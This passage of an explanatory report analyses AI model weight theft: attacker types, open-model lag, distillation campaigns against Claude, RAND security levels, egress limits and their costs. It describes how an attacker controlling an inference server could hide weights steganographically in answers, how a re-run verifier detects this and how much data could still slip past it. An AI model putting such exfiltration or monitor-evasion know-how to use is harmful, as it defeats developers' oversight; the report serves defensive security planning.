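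| Leaker | Publishes the files | A place to upload them | The developer and the public |
| State | Uses the model secretly | Chips and staff, which it often has already | Its rivals and the targets of its operations |

An extortionist can demand a ransom for a stolen model without ever running it. Paying doesn't end the threat, because the developer can't check whether the thief has deleted every copy. The payment might delay publication, which has some value for a model that will lose its lead within months.

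If a thief publishes stolen weights, the model reaches the largest number of people, including those who could never have stolen it. But the theft also becomes public, so defenders can start preparing and the developer knows it has a weakness to fix. A state that keeps the weights to itself adds far fewer users, but it may use them for years without the developer noticing. The weakness would then stay open, and the state could use it to steal the next model.

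To run a large model, a thief needs enough connected chips to hold it in memory. One terabyte of weights needs at least 13 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. A criminal group can rent such chips, and using them for a single operation need not cost much. In one of AISI's tests, models attacked a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. A run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus at Anthropic's normal price, and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

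The thief also needs the architecture and the software to run the model. Ready-made software exists for popular open-weight models, but a closed model with an unusual design may need special code. A thief who breaks into the servers that run the model might steal this code along with the weights, but one who takes only the weights needs skilled engineers to reconstruct the code. A state can assign people to this for months, whereas a small criminal group might prefer to sell the files or download an open model.

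### How the loss shrinks with time

Stolen weights lose much of their value once people can download an equally good model for free. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day up to 28 May, its researchers found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model, as measured by an index that combines the results of many tests.

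The estimated lag depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch treated an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of simulations that allowed for measurement error. If the open model instead needed a higher estimated score, the lag would be six months.

In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February. On longer simulated attacks it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November, but AISI considers this weaker evidence because it includes fewer tests. In October, Epoch AI put the lag in hacking skills at six to seven months, using the newer GLM-5.3.

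The loss depends heavily on how many months open models take to catch up. If the lag is four months, a thief who copies a model three months after its release is one month ahead of what everyone can download. If it is seven months, the thief is four months ahead. A developer could therefore relax protection for an old model sooner in fields where open models catch up faster.

These figures may be too low. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers optimize more for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Applying that factor to Epoch's estimate would give a lag of nearly eight months. But private testers often run open models through outside companies, whose versions may perform worse than the originals, according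 to the same analysis.

### When a stolen model keeps its value

The lag counts from the day a closed model is released, but its weights exist earlier. If a developer keeps a model internal for three months and open models catch up four months after release, a thief who steals the weights at the start of the internal period has a seven-month lead. A developer may also never release its best model. Epoch AI notes that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models, and its comparison excludes models without enough public test results.

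The lag isn't stable either. AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open models will match the jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found that Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, was well behind the most recent leading models. Open models could also fall further behind if companies stop publishing them. Epoch AI mentions signs that Alibaba and Meta were moving towards closed models, though Meta reportedly still planned to release open versions eventually.

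Repeated theft keeps a thief's advantage from fading. A thief who copies one model gains a few months, but one who stays in the network for three years and copies every new model has the best one available for all three years. This matters most with states, which have the patience and the motive to stay hidden. Detecting an intruder can therefore be worth far more than the model they have already taken.

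Some uses of a stolen model would still benefit the thief long after free models have caught up with it. For example, a state could use it to find software flaws and keep them for later. The longest-lasting effect would come from a model that speeds up AI research. Epoch AI considers the research help that companies get from their own models "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" as of April 2026, but expects this to change within a few years. A thief could then use a stolen model to build better ones. The leading companies would still have more chips for experiments, so the thief would not necessarily catch up with them.

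### Distillation as a substitute for theft

Weight security denies a thief only the difference between what they would gain from the weights and what they could get some other way. For criminals who can't train a model, the main alternative is an open-weight model. A company or state with its own chips can also use distillation.

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The companies bought access through resellers that spread the traffic over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

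A later Anthropic report, described in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), names seven Chinese developers and gives much larger numbers. Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to people linked to Alibaba alone. It says they added a fixed instruction to every request that made Claude reveal its reasoning before it answered, and that Alibaba then used the reasoning to train its own Qwen models.

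These numbers come from a company that competes with the accused and supports export controls against China, but others have made similar accusations. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* reports that three US agencies, including the FBI, published a joint warning on 8 September 2026. China called the allegations unfounded and said that distillation is common in the industry.

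How much distillation achieves is unclear. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, the author's tentative guess is that it can cut the computing power needed for a model several times over, but probably not tenfold. Distilling DeepSeek's R1 model takes only about four billion tokens, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. But the smaller the copy, the more ability it loses:

| Model | Active parameters | Score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions |
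|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (original) | 37 billion | 71.5% |
| Distilled copy | 32 billion | 62.1% |
| Distilled copy | 14 billion | 59.1% |
| Distilled copy | 7 billion | 49.1% |
| Distilled copy | 1.5 billion | 33.8% |

Distilled models may do well on particular tests but worse in general. Strong reasoning usually takes further training in which the model learns from its own attempts, so someone copying a model this way still needs chips and engineers. Distillation is also impossible if the developer gives nobody access to the model. Someone who steals the weights gets the whole model without these problems.

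Developers can defend against distillation too. Anthropic says its new defences have cut distillation by 90–99%, according to CNN Chile, but admits that it has not yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around them. Distillers can avoid such defences by buying logs of other people's conversations with a model, a practice that Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes as hard to stop.

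Blocking distillation would make a model's weights more attractive to steal. Distillation probably helps open models keep up with closed ones, so without it they might fall further behind, and a stolen model would then keep its value for longer. A developer that blocks distillation therefore has more reason to protect its weights than one whose model is easy to distil.

### Stolen methods

A well-equipped rival can also steal the methods behind a model. Weights can reveal some of these methods, so stealing them may help the thief build later models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that from 2012 to 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a roughly threefold reduction each year. A company that obtained a year's worth of secret improvements could match the leader's earlier results with about a third of the computing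 power. Making up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power would take more than two years' worth of improvements.

In practice the gain would be smaller, because many improvements are public and rivals discover others themselves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some methods give their owner an advantage for only weeks, and others perhaps for years. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training technique that makes language models more useful by rewarding answers that people prefer. Stealing it before publication would not have given a thief a working model, but the thief could have used it to improve every model they trained afterwards.

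Protecting methods requires different measures than protecting weights. For their insight security levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors, most taken from RAND's work on weights. Six are new: hidden instructions in training data, former employees, conversations that draw out secrets, surveillance from outside, surveillance from inside, and reading over someone's shoulder. Limiting how much data can leave the network does little against most of these.

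Experts judged that even amateurs could exploit several of the 44 attack vectors, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. But amateurs can't use a stolen training method themselves, so strong weight security protects a developer well against criminals even if its methods leak. The same security is worth less against a state that can train large models, unless the developer also guards its methods.

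## What each security level costs and what it buys

A developer that has assessed its likely attackers and the damage a theft would cause also needs to know what protection costs and how much it lowers the risk. RAND noted in its 2024 report that cost and effort rise significantly from level to level, and advised developers to get one level working well before paying for the next. The table lists some of the main measures added at each level.

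| | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | Only on servers | In a few central locations, on dedicated machines | In physically separate setups with no other use | On an isolated network or in sealed special-purpose devices |
| Limit on outgoing data | None | Under 1% of the weights a year, for staff who run their own code on them | About 5% of the weights a year, over all connections | 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network |
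| Independent layers of defence | No set number | Two | Four | Eight |
| Security team | Someone on call at all hours | Two dozen people or 5% of staff, whichever is more | About 100 people or more | As SL4, plus specialists who search for zero-days |

### SL2 closes the obvious gaps

SL1 consists mostly of measures a modern company takes anyway, such as antivirus software, a firewall and a second login step. SL2 adds rules about the weights themselves. Staff may keep them only on servers, in encrypted form. To access them, staff need a hardware key, a small device that proves who they are, and must use it again after perhaps a minute of inactivity. A thief who tricks someone into revealing a password can't get in without the device. The developer also logs every access, searches its network for stray copies, and hires an outside firm to attack the system before treating it as secure.

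These measures are aimed at the two routes on which lone professionals did best in RAND's feasibility scores, tricking staff and exploiting software that the company hadn't updated. Hardware keys and mock phishing emails help protect against attempts to trick staff. To keep software updated, SL2 requires staff to install security updates within seven days on their devices and within 21 days on the systems that serve customers.

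Few of these measures are unusual. A developer that rents machines from a large cloud provider already has the guarded data centre that SL2 requires. In its later work on protecting ideas, RAND also found that the lower-level measures resemble industry best practice, which most leading developers might already follow. The hard part of SL2 is applying the rules everywhere, including to forgotten copies of the weights.

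### SL3 restricts the developer's own staff

SL3 has to stop insiders as well as criminal groups, so it limits what even authorized people can do with the weights. Under RAND's 2024 benchmark, nobody can simply open the files and read them. The developer can choose between three kinds of access:

- Staff use the model only through functions that the security team has checked, for example one that takes text and returns text.
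- Staff run any code they like on a server that holds the weights, but the server can send out only a trickle of data, such as 400 kilobytes an hour.
- Staff work freely with the weights on computers in a closed room, with no network connection and no electronic devices going in or out.

The closed room suits the most flexible research, but it is expensive and hard to scale. RAND also limits access to 100 people for the server with limited output and 50 for the closed room, and lets at most 20 people make copies of the weights. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code.

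The benchmark also includes an insider programme. The developer runs background checks on all employees, screens those with access to the weights every six months, and trains everyone to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data, in which colleagues had noticed something worrying before the arrest in almost 40% of cases. Reporting can help, but colleagues seem to have noticed nothing in most of those cases, so the developer also needs technical limits.

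The last major addition is a second independent layer of defence. RAND counts a layer as independent only if the developer believes it would hold after every other layer had failed completely. Testers attack each layer separately, and the whole system fails the test if any layer fails.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published in August, sets out SL3 more formally as 262 controls, which are specific requirements that a company can assign to someone and check. RAND adapted them from Special Publication 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The controls address 31 attack vectors, close to the 29 that the 2024 scores put within reach of OC3. RAND expects developers can introduce the controls in stages within six to 12 months. A company starting from nothing would have to complete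 between 22 and 44 a month, but one that already follows the NIST catalogue could reuse much of its existing work.

That timetable may be optimistic for companies with thousands of staff and established ways of working. In May 2024, RAND gave a similar estimate for seven urgent measures, including fewer people with access, hardened interfaces and insider programmes. None of them was widely used at the time. Much later, Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the Financial Times that the two companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*.

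Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports that the newspaper's rating of the two companies, at or just below SL3, came from two unnamed people and that Reuters could not verify it. If the rating is right, two of the richest AI developers have gone more than two years without finishing a level that RAND considers a year's work. Lack of money is probably not the only reason. Security experts cited in World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高* blame the financial cost, but also the fear of losing ground to competitors and the government's small role.

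### SL4 and SL5 change the buildings and the hardware

At SL4 the developer stops trusting ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, because a state may know of flaws in both. It keeps the weights in a separate setup, which can be anything from a single server to a whole data centre. All traffic in and out passes through simple special-purpose devices that can't run an intruder's code. Logs go over a one-way link to a separate network, so an intruder can't erase them.

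Confidential computing was the measure experts agreed on most strongly. Weights are normally encrypted on disk, but a server has to decrypt them to run the model, and an intruder who controls the server can then read them. With confidential computing, the processor creates the encryption key inside a protected area of the chip and never releases it. The processor decrypts the weights only there, and runs only code that the developer has checked and signed in advance. That code can output the model's answers but not the weights. An intruder who takes over the rest of the server sees only encrypted data. RAND warned in 2024 that the technology was not yet ready for everyday use on AI chips, and that the available versions did not protect against someone with physical access to the chip.

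Under SL4, staff also can't take phones near the weights. Changes to the code that handles the weights wait at least 24 hours, so that an attacker who has taken over several employees' computers can't approve a malicious change overnight. The security team can veto product decisions, and the company vets its investors. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet the requirements, since the developer needs at least a separate room for its hardware. A company that rents most of its computing power would have to negotiate special arrangements or build its own data centres.

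SL5 goes further by cutting the weights off from the outside world. Research takes place on an isolated network, where nobody may work alone and several people must approve anything that leaves. To serve customers, the developer would need a machine-learning version of a hardware security module, a sealed device that banks and others use to hold secret keys. This version would answer requests but could not release the weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024 and concluded that SL5 was not yet achievable.

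Some SL5 rules require accepting severe losses to prevent theft. If someone loses the password or key to encrypted weights, nobody can recover the weights. If the service breaks down, engineers are not allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network to repair it. SL5 also requires bodyguards for executives and staff who handle sensitive material.

### Buying time with egress limits

An egress limit caps how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The time a thief needs is the size of the files divided by the rate at which they can leave. For a two-terabyte model:

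| Rate | Time to copy the model |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte per second | 33 minutes |
| 10 megabytes per second | 2.3 days |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 231 days |
| 400 kilobytes per hour (RAND's SL3 example) | About 570 years |

At the fastest rate, the theft would finish before most security teams understood the first alarm. At 10 megabytes per second, a team that notices the traffic has a good chance of stopping it. At 100 kilobytes per second, copying takes longer than the four to seven months that open-weight models have recently needed to catch up with closed ones, so the thief would gain little. Compression shortens these times, so RAND advises developers to assume that the weights are at least ten times smaller than the stored files.

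The limit on outgoing data has to cover all routes combined. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) gives the example of an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. RAND's SL3 limit applies only to some kinds of staff access, with a suggested quota of one gigabyte a month per researcher. At that rate, a thief using one account would need 167 years to take a two-terabyte model, but an attacker using 50 researchers' accounts would need only 40 months.

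At SL4, the limit on outgoing data covers all connections and hardware enforces it, for example through cables that can't carry more, so an intruder who takes over the software can't raise it. SL5 lets data leave only on small storage devices, after several people have reviewed it. Its limit of 50 gigabytes a month seems looser than SL4's, since it would let a two-terabyte model out in 40 months.

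Limits on outgoing data are easiest to apply where little data needs to leave. Text is compact. At about four bytes per token, a connection of 100 kilobytes per second carries 25,000 tokens a second, enough to serve 500 people at 50 tokens a second each. A popular service needs far more. Rinberg and colleagues describe a one-terabyte model whose servers send out about a terabyte a day. RAND's SL4 limit of 5% of the model's size per year would allow those servers only 137 megabytes a day, roughly 1/7,300 of what they send.

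A developer could spread its customers over many separate copies of the model. But if each copy had its own 5% limit, a thief who controlled 20 of them could collect the whole model within a year.

The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about egress limits. Some considered them an extremely useful defence that would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. Each view is plausible for some systems. Researchers who need only charts and test scores from a model can work under a low limit, but a low limit on the public service would shut out paying customers.

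### Checking answers for hidden weights

An attacker who controls a server that answers customers' requests can steal the weights without opening a separate connection, by hiding pieces of them in ordinary-looking answers, a technique called steganography, and collecting them through a customer account. The developer can't solve this with a tight egress limit because the answers have to go out.

Rinberg and colleagues propose checking the model's answers for hidden data instead. A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one using a random-looking number generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the model, the seed and the customer's request can therefore repeat the process. A server that hides data in its answers has to choose some tokens differently, and those tokens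 won't match the repeated run.

The method has three steps:

1. The main server answers the customer.
2. A separate, isolated server runs the same model on the request and the answer, and uses the seed to work out which tokens an honest server would have picked.
3. If too many tokens are implausible, the system raises an alarm.

Checking a model's output takes less computing than generating it, because a model can process a finished text several times faster than it can write one. Two runs can differ even without tampering, since small rounding differences between chips can change a token, so the check relies on measuring how much variation is normal. An attacker can still hide a small amount of data within that variation.

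Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on open-weight models with three to 30 billion parameters. For the largest, they calculate that an attacker could hide data in less than 0.5% of the outgoing information without being caught. At that rate, an attacker could steal at most five gigabytes a day from a one-terabyte model that sends out a terabyte a day, so the theft would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

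A busier service would leak its weights sooner, because the amount of hidden data grows with traffic. At ten terabytes a day, the same 0.5% would leak the whole model in about 20 days. The method allows much more data out than RAND's SL4 limit but, unlike that limit, lets a popular service keep running.

The method's false alarm rate is unclear. It is below 1% in the paper's abstract but 0.01% in the introduction. For a company that handles millions of requests a day, that hundredfold difference could determine whether anyone can follow up on the alarms. The protection also depends on the attacker not controlling the checking server, and it does nothing against someone who steals a backup. One of the researchers works at Anthropic, so at least one leading developer is interested in the idea. Rinberg and colleagues add that the same checks would find ordinary software faults, which could make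 the cost easier to justify.

### Why uneven spending buys little

An attacker needs only one way in. Suppose a developer has four independent weak points, such as its software, its staff, its suppliers and its buildings, and each gives an attacker a 10% chance of stealing the weights in a year. The chance of a theft through at least one of them is

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 34%

If the developer spends its whole budget on software security and halves the software risk to 5%, the total risk falls only to 31%. Even perfect software security would leave it at 27%. Halving all four risks instead would reduce the total to 19%.

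In practice, weak points are rarely equally risky. If staff account for a 30% risk and the other three for 5% each, the total is 40%. Halving the staff risk brings the total down to 27%, but halving the software risk only brings it down to 38%. A developer should therefore spend first on the route with the highest risk, and move on when another route becomes the worst. Security teams may find this hard, since people who are good at securing software tend to notice software problems and know how to fix them.

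An attacker has to get through every layer of defence, so each independent layer lowers the chance of a successful attack. A criminal group with a 20% chance of defeating each layer has a 4% chance of defeating two. A state with a large stock of unknown software flaws might have a 60% chance against each layer. It would get through two layers 36% of the time, four layers 13% of the time and eight layers less than 2% of the time. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why RAND asks for more layers against states.

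The calculation holds only if the layers are independent. If there is a 5% chance that the attacker can recruit an administrator who controls all eight layers, the risk can't fall below 5%, however many layers the company adds. Extra layers also help only on the route they protect. Eight layers around the main copy don't protect a second copy on a partner's server.

A developer would ideally adopt the most effective measures first, but the experts could not say which those are. RAND found more agreement about which measures belong at each level than about which contribute most to security. The SL3 list includes decoys, such as fake weight files that set off an alarm when opened, although RAND notes that many experts think they don't work.

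### What the levels cost in money

RAND's 2024 benchmarks include staff numbers but no prices. Gupta reports that Anthropic says it has invested significantly in protecting its weights, but gives no amount.

If a security specialist costs a company $400,000 a year, the minimum SL3 team of 24 costs roughly $9.6 million a year, and an SL4 team of 100 costs roughly $40 million. Above 480 employees, the 5% rule determines the size of the SL3 team, so a company with 2,000 employees needs 100 people for SL3. For such a company, SL4 mainly requires rarer skills. At least ten team members must have worked against, or as part of, the most capable state hacking groups, and others must be able to find important zero-days themselves.

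With the losses assumed earlier ($200 million for the developer and $600 million for everyone else), the team would have to cut the yearly probability of theft by five percentage points for its benefit to society to match its cost of $40 million a year. For the benefit to the developer alone to match that cost, the cut would have to be 20 points. Few developers would expect such a large reduction unless they thought a state was likely to attack them soon.

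Lost research time may cost more than salaries. If the SL4 rules slowed a research programme worth $1 billion a year by 5%, the delay would cost about $50 million, more than the whole security team, while a 1% slowdown would cost $10 million. Whether SL4 seems reasonable can therefore depend on the estimated slowdown.

### What too much security costs

Stronger security can be a mistake even when a developer can afford it. A developer that protects a model more than the threat justifies (over-provisioning) gives up something every day to prevent a theft that is unlikely or would do little harm.

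The most obvious drawback of higher security is slower work. RAND acknowledges that popular software for debugging models and studying how they work needs full access to the weights, which SL3 forbids. Researchers would have to rebuild such tools or use them in the closed room. At SL4, popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail the security review because they depend on so much outside code. Rosen told the Financial Times that stronger protection could slow model improvement, and according to World Journal she also spoke of a real economic cost. She supports stronger protection, so the concern is not just an excuse from companies that don't want to pay for it.

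Restricting access also excludes people who could do useful work. Some of the experts insisted that the weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. A simple calculation supports the first group. If each person with access has a one in 1,000 chance per year of stealing the weights or losing control of their account to a thief, the yearly risk is about 2% with 20 people, 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000.

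But the calculation assumes that everyone has the same kind of access. Someone who can only send text to the model adds much less risk than someone who can copy the files. RAND therefore suggests easing the conflict with better interfaces, which let many people work with a model while very few can copy its files.

Outside safety testing becomes harder too. RAND's SL3 list bars outside services from accessing the weights, and SL4 bars them from the whole protected setup. Independent researchers who want to examine a model's inner workings or retrain it would have to rely on the developer's own interfaces. Testers may also need to use a highly capable model without the usual monitoring and restrictions to learn what it can do without its safeguards, but RAND advises against offering a separate way to do this.

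If security keeps independent testers away from a dangerous model, the public may be less safe even though the weights are harder to steal. A developer can reduce this conflict by giving testers special access that it monitors, but then the testers depend on the company they are supposed to check.

Fear of foreign spies can also turn into suspicion of foreign staff. None of RAND's measures mentions nationality, but SL4 calls for some monitoring of employees and a reliability programme like the US one for people who work with nuclear weapons. A manager who has been warned about Chinese intelligence may apply such rules more harshly to Chinese colleagues. This would be unfair and drive away talented researchers in a field that recruits worldwide.

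Screening by nationality would also be poor security. It would have missed two of the spies RAND uses as examples: Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who said he spied for money, and Ana Montes, a US intelligence official whom Cuba recruited because she opposed American policy in Central America.

RAND cites reports that Russia threatened to kill the families of Ukrainian intelligence officers to make them spy, and that China intimidates exiles around the world. Employees with relatives in such countries may therefore face pressure that others don't. A developer can limit what any single employee can take. It can also make it safe to report a threat, because an employee who expects to lose their job for reporting one has a reason to keep quiet.

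Finally, money and skilled staff used to protect weights are not available for reducing other risks. Even perfect weight security does not stop customers from misusing a model or the model from behaving dangerously on its own. If a developer plans to spend $40 million on an SL4 team, but a free download will match its model in five months, it might prevent more harm by spending part of that money on safeguards against misuse. If the model could speed up weapons research or the development of its own successors, the SL4 team might be the company's most valuable expense.

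## Choosing a level when the threat is uncertain

A developer can have estimates of its attackers, its potential loss and the price of each security level, and still not know which level to choose. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave that decision to each organisation's cost-benefit analysis. Economists and decision theorists have proposed several rules for making it, and these rules can lead to different levels from the same estimates.

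An invented example helps to compare them. A company has one valuable model, which it can protect at SL2 for $5 million a year, at SL3 for $20 million or at SL4 for $80 million. A theft would cost it $500 million. It doesn't know who wants the weights, so it considers three possible threats. Either only criminals are interested, or a state takes an ordinary interest, or a state makes the company a top priority. The company guesses the following chances of a theft in any one year:

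| Threat | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only criminals | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| A state's ordinary interest | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| A state's top priority | 90% | 80% | 60% |

The yearly cost of a level is its price plus the chance of a theft multiplied by the loss. For SL3 against a state's ordinary interest, this gives 20 + 0.20 × 500, or $120 million. The other combinations work out as follows, in millions of dollars:

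| Threat | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only criminals | 55 | 30 | 85 | SL3 |
| A state's ordinary interest | 205 | 120 | 105 | SL4 |
| A state's top priority | 455 | 420 | 380 | SL4 |

SL3 costs less than SL2 in every row, so the company can reject SL2 without knowing anything about its attackers. The choice between SL3 and SL4 does depend on the attacker. SL4 costs $55 million more if only criminals attack, but $15 million less against a state's ordinary interest and $40 million less against its top-priority operation.

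### Lowest expected cost

The most common rule is to give each threat a probability, average the costs, and choose the level with the lowest average. If C is the price of a level, L the loss from a theft, p the probability of each threat and q the chance of a theft under that threat, then

expected cost = C + L × (p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + p₃q₃)

Say the company thinks there is a 60% chance that only criminals are interested, a 30% chance of ordinary state interest and a 10% chance that it is a state's top priority. For SL3, the expected cost is

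20 + 500 × (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.80) = $96 million

SL2 comes to $140 million and SL4 to $120.5 million, so the company should choose SL3.

The sum in brackets is the overall chance of a theft, which is 15.2% at SL3 and 8.1% at SL4. Moving up to SL4 costs another $60 million a year and prevents an average of 0.071 thefts a year. That is about $845 million for each theft prevented, so the move is worth the money if a theft costs more than that, but not if it costs $500 million.

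If a theft would also cost other people more than $345 million, SL4 is cheaper for society, although SL3 is still cheaper for the company.

The main weakness of the expected-cost rule is that someone has to supply the odds, but the company can at least test how much the odds matter. The next table repeats the calculation for other odds, listed in the order criminals, ordinary state interest, top priority. Costs are again in millions of dollars.

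| Odds | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 9%, 1% | 72.5 | 42 | 89.8 | SL3 |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 140 | 96 | 120.5 | SL3 |
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 195 | 144 | 152 | SL3 |
| One third each | 238.3 | 190 | 190 | SL3 and SL4 tie |
| 20%, 50%, 30% | 250 | 192 | 183.5 | SL4 |

If ordinary state interest stays three times as likely as top-priority interest, the company should switch to SL4 only when it thinks the chance of any state interest is above about 72%. Its first guess was 40%, so that guess could be quite wrong without changing which level it should choose.

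The company can choose without percentages. SL3 costs no more than SL4 on average as long as "only criminals" is the most likely of the three threats, because the $55 million that SL4 wastes in that case equals the total of the $15 million and $40 million it saves in the other two. Real figures would rarely match so exactly, but a ranking of threats will often be enough, and it may be all that a company has. *Uncertainty in Cyber Security Investments*, a 2017 paper on tools for choosing defences, notes that security managers often have only a rough estimate of the relative size of known threats.

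### The Gordon-Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, applied the expected-cost rule to a company that can spend any amount on security and doesn't have to choose among a few fixed levels. In their model, v is the probability that an attack succeeds without extra spending, and S(z, v) is the probability that remains after the company spends z. L is the loss multiplied by the probability that anyone attacks. The company chooses the z that gives the largest value of

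[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The best amount to spend on security is the point at which the next dollar lowers the expected loss by exactly one dollar. In one of their cases, a company is certain to suffer a $400,000 breach if it spends nothing. Spending $100,000 halves the risk, $200,000 cuts it to a third, and so on. The total of spending and expected loss is $400,000 with no spending, $300,000 if the company spends $100,000 and about $333,000 if it spends $200,000. The best choice is to spend $100,000, a quarter of the loss expected with no spending.

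Gordon and Loeb examined two families of curves for how risk falls with spending. In both, the best amount to spend is at most 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss the company would expect without the extra spending. They also found that a company should not always spend most on its most vulnerable information. In one family, with a $400,000 loss, spending nothing is best if the initial chance of a breach is below about 10%, or if it is above about 70%, because protection is then too expensive for what it achieves.

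Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, proved the 37% limit for a much larger group of curves, which mathematicians call log-convex. On such a curve, each dollar removes at most as large a fraction of the remaining risk as the dollar before it. The proof has three steps:

1. At the best amount z, the last dollar saves exactly one dollar. If the remaining expected loss is R, that dollar removes a fraction 1/R of it.
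2. Every earlier dollar removed at least the same fraction, so the expected loss before any spending was at least R × e^(z/R).
3. As a share of that original loss, z is therefore at most (z/R) × e^(−z/R). An expression of the form x × e^(−x) is never larger than 1/e, so z can't exceed 37%.

Lelarge also describes a situation that leads to such a curve, in which a company can choose from many independent protections that each cut the risk by some factor. The company buys the best value first, and it can buy part of a protection if it can't afford all of it. Security levels don't meet this last condition, and Lelarge notes that real investments in security technology more naturally come in steps.

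At SL2, the invented company has a 27% chance of a theft and an expected loss of $135 million, so the Gordon-Loeb limit is about $50 million of extra spending. SL3 costs $15 million more than SL2 and fits under the limit, while SL4 costs $75 million more and doesn't. This agrees with the expected-cost rule.

Suppose the company then learns that a state takes an ordinary interest in it. Its expected loss at SL2 rises to $200 million and the limit to $73.6 million, still just below the extra $75 million that SL4 costs. But SL4 has the lowest total of spending and expected loss against this threat. If the company could buy SL4 in small increments, each removing the same fraction of the remaining risk, it would stop after about $62 million of extra spending, which is within the limit. Since it must buy all of SL4 or none of it, it should exceed the limit.

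Gordon and Loeb stated that their result assumes a company already has some security in place, and that new spending has no fixed costs and can be increased by any amount. They left open whether the limit held for every curve that meets their general assumptions.

It does not. The first counterexamples came from Hausken, who used curves on which the first dollars achieve little and later ones much more. A half-finished isolated network behaves like this, because it protects the weights only once every connection is closed. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, objected that Hausken had departed a long way from the original model and looked for counterexamples within it. In his main example, the risk falls to

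v × (1 − z/b)^k

and reaches zero when spending reaches b. If k is 3, the best amount can be as much as 44% of the expected loss. As k falls towards 2, the figure approaches 50%. Values of k between 1 and 2 break one technical requirement about the smoothness of the curve, which Willemson considers unnecessary, and they allow the best amount to come close to 100%. The example describes a threat that a company can remove entirely with a programme of known cost. If every dollar is about as useful as the last until the threat is gone, there is no reason to stop at 37%.

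The rule is weaker still when the attacker reacts to the defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who weighs costs and gains. In this model, the defender's best level of spending can be as high as the entire potential loss, and the Gordon-Loeb result is too low over broad ranges of initial vulnerability. A small change in vulnerability can also move the best level from nothing to the entire potential loss. Deterrence plausibly explains these jumps, because defences achieve little until they are strong enough to make the attacker give up.

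In *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), Gordon, Loeb and Zhou acknowledge the counterexamples but defend the model as a practical guide. They show how a company can use it to decide on spending $1 million at a time. In one example, data worth $100 million has a 20% chance of a breach, so the expected loss is $20 million. The first million halves the risk, which cuts the expected loss by $10 million. The second cuts it by $3.3 million, the third by $1.7 million and the fourth by exactly $1 million, so the company stops there. A developer could use the same test to choose a point between levels, for example by deciding which individual SL4 measures to add to an SL3 programme, provided that each measure protects the weakest route to the weights.

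The test requires knowing how much risk each million removes, which hardly anyone has measured. In a later paper, *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson discusses a Japanese study of email viruses that seemed to support one of the two original curves. The study compared that curve only with the other one, so an untested curve might fit better.

A more basic problem for AI weights is that Gordon and Loeb assume a single threat and a company that cares only about average costs, and they exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national or public assets. A customer database fits these assumptions much better than an AI model that could help attack other countries. The 37% limit is still a useful check on the budget of an ordinary AI company. If a security team asks for 60% of the expected loss, it should be able to point to a large fixed cost,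 a threat it can remove completely, or an attacker it can deter.

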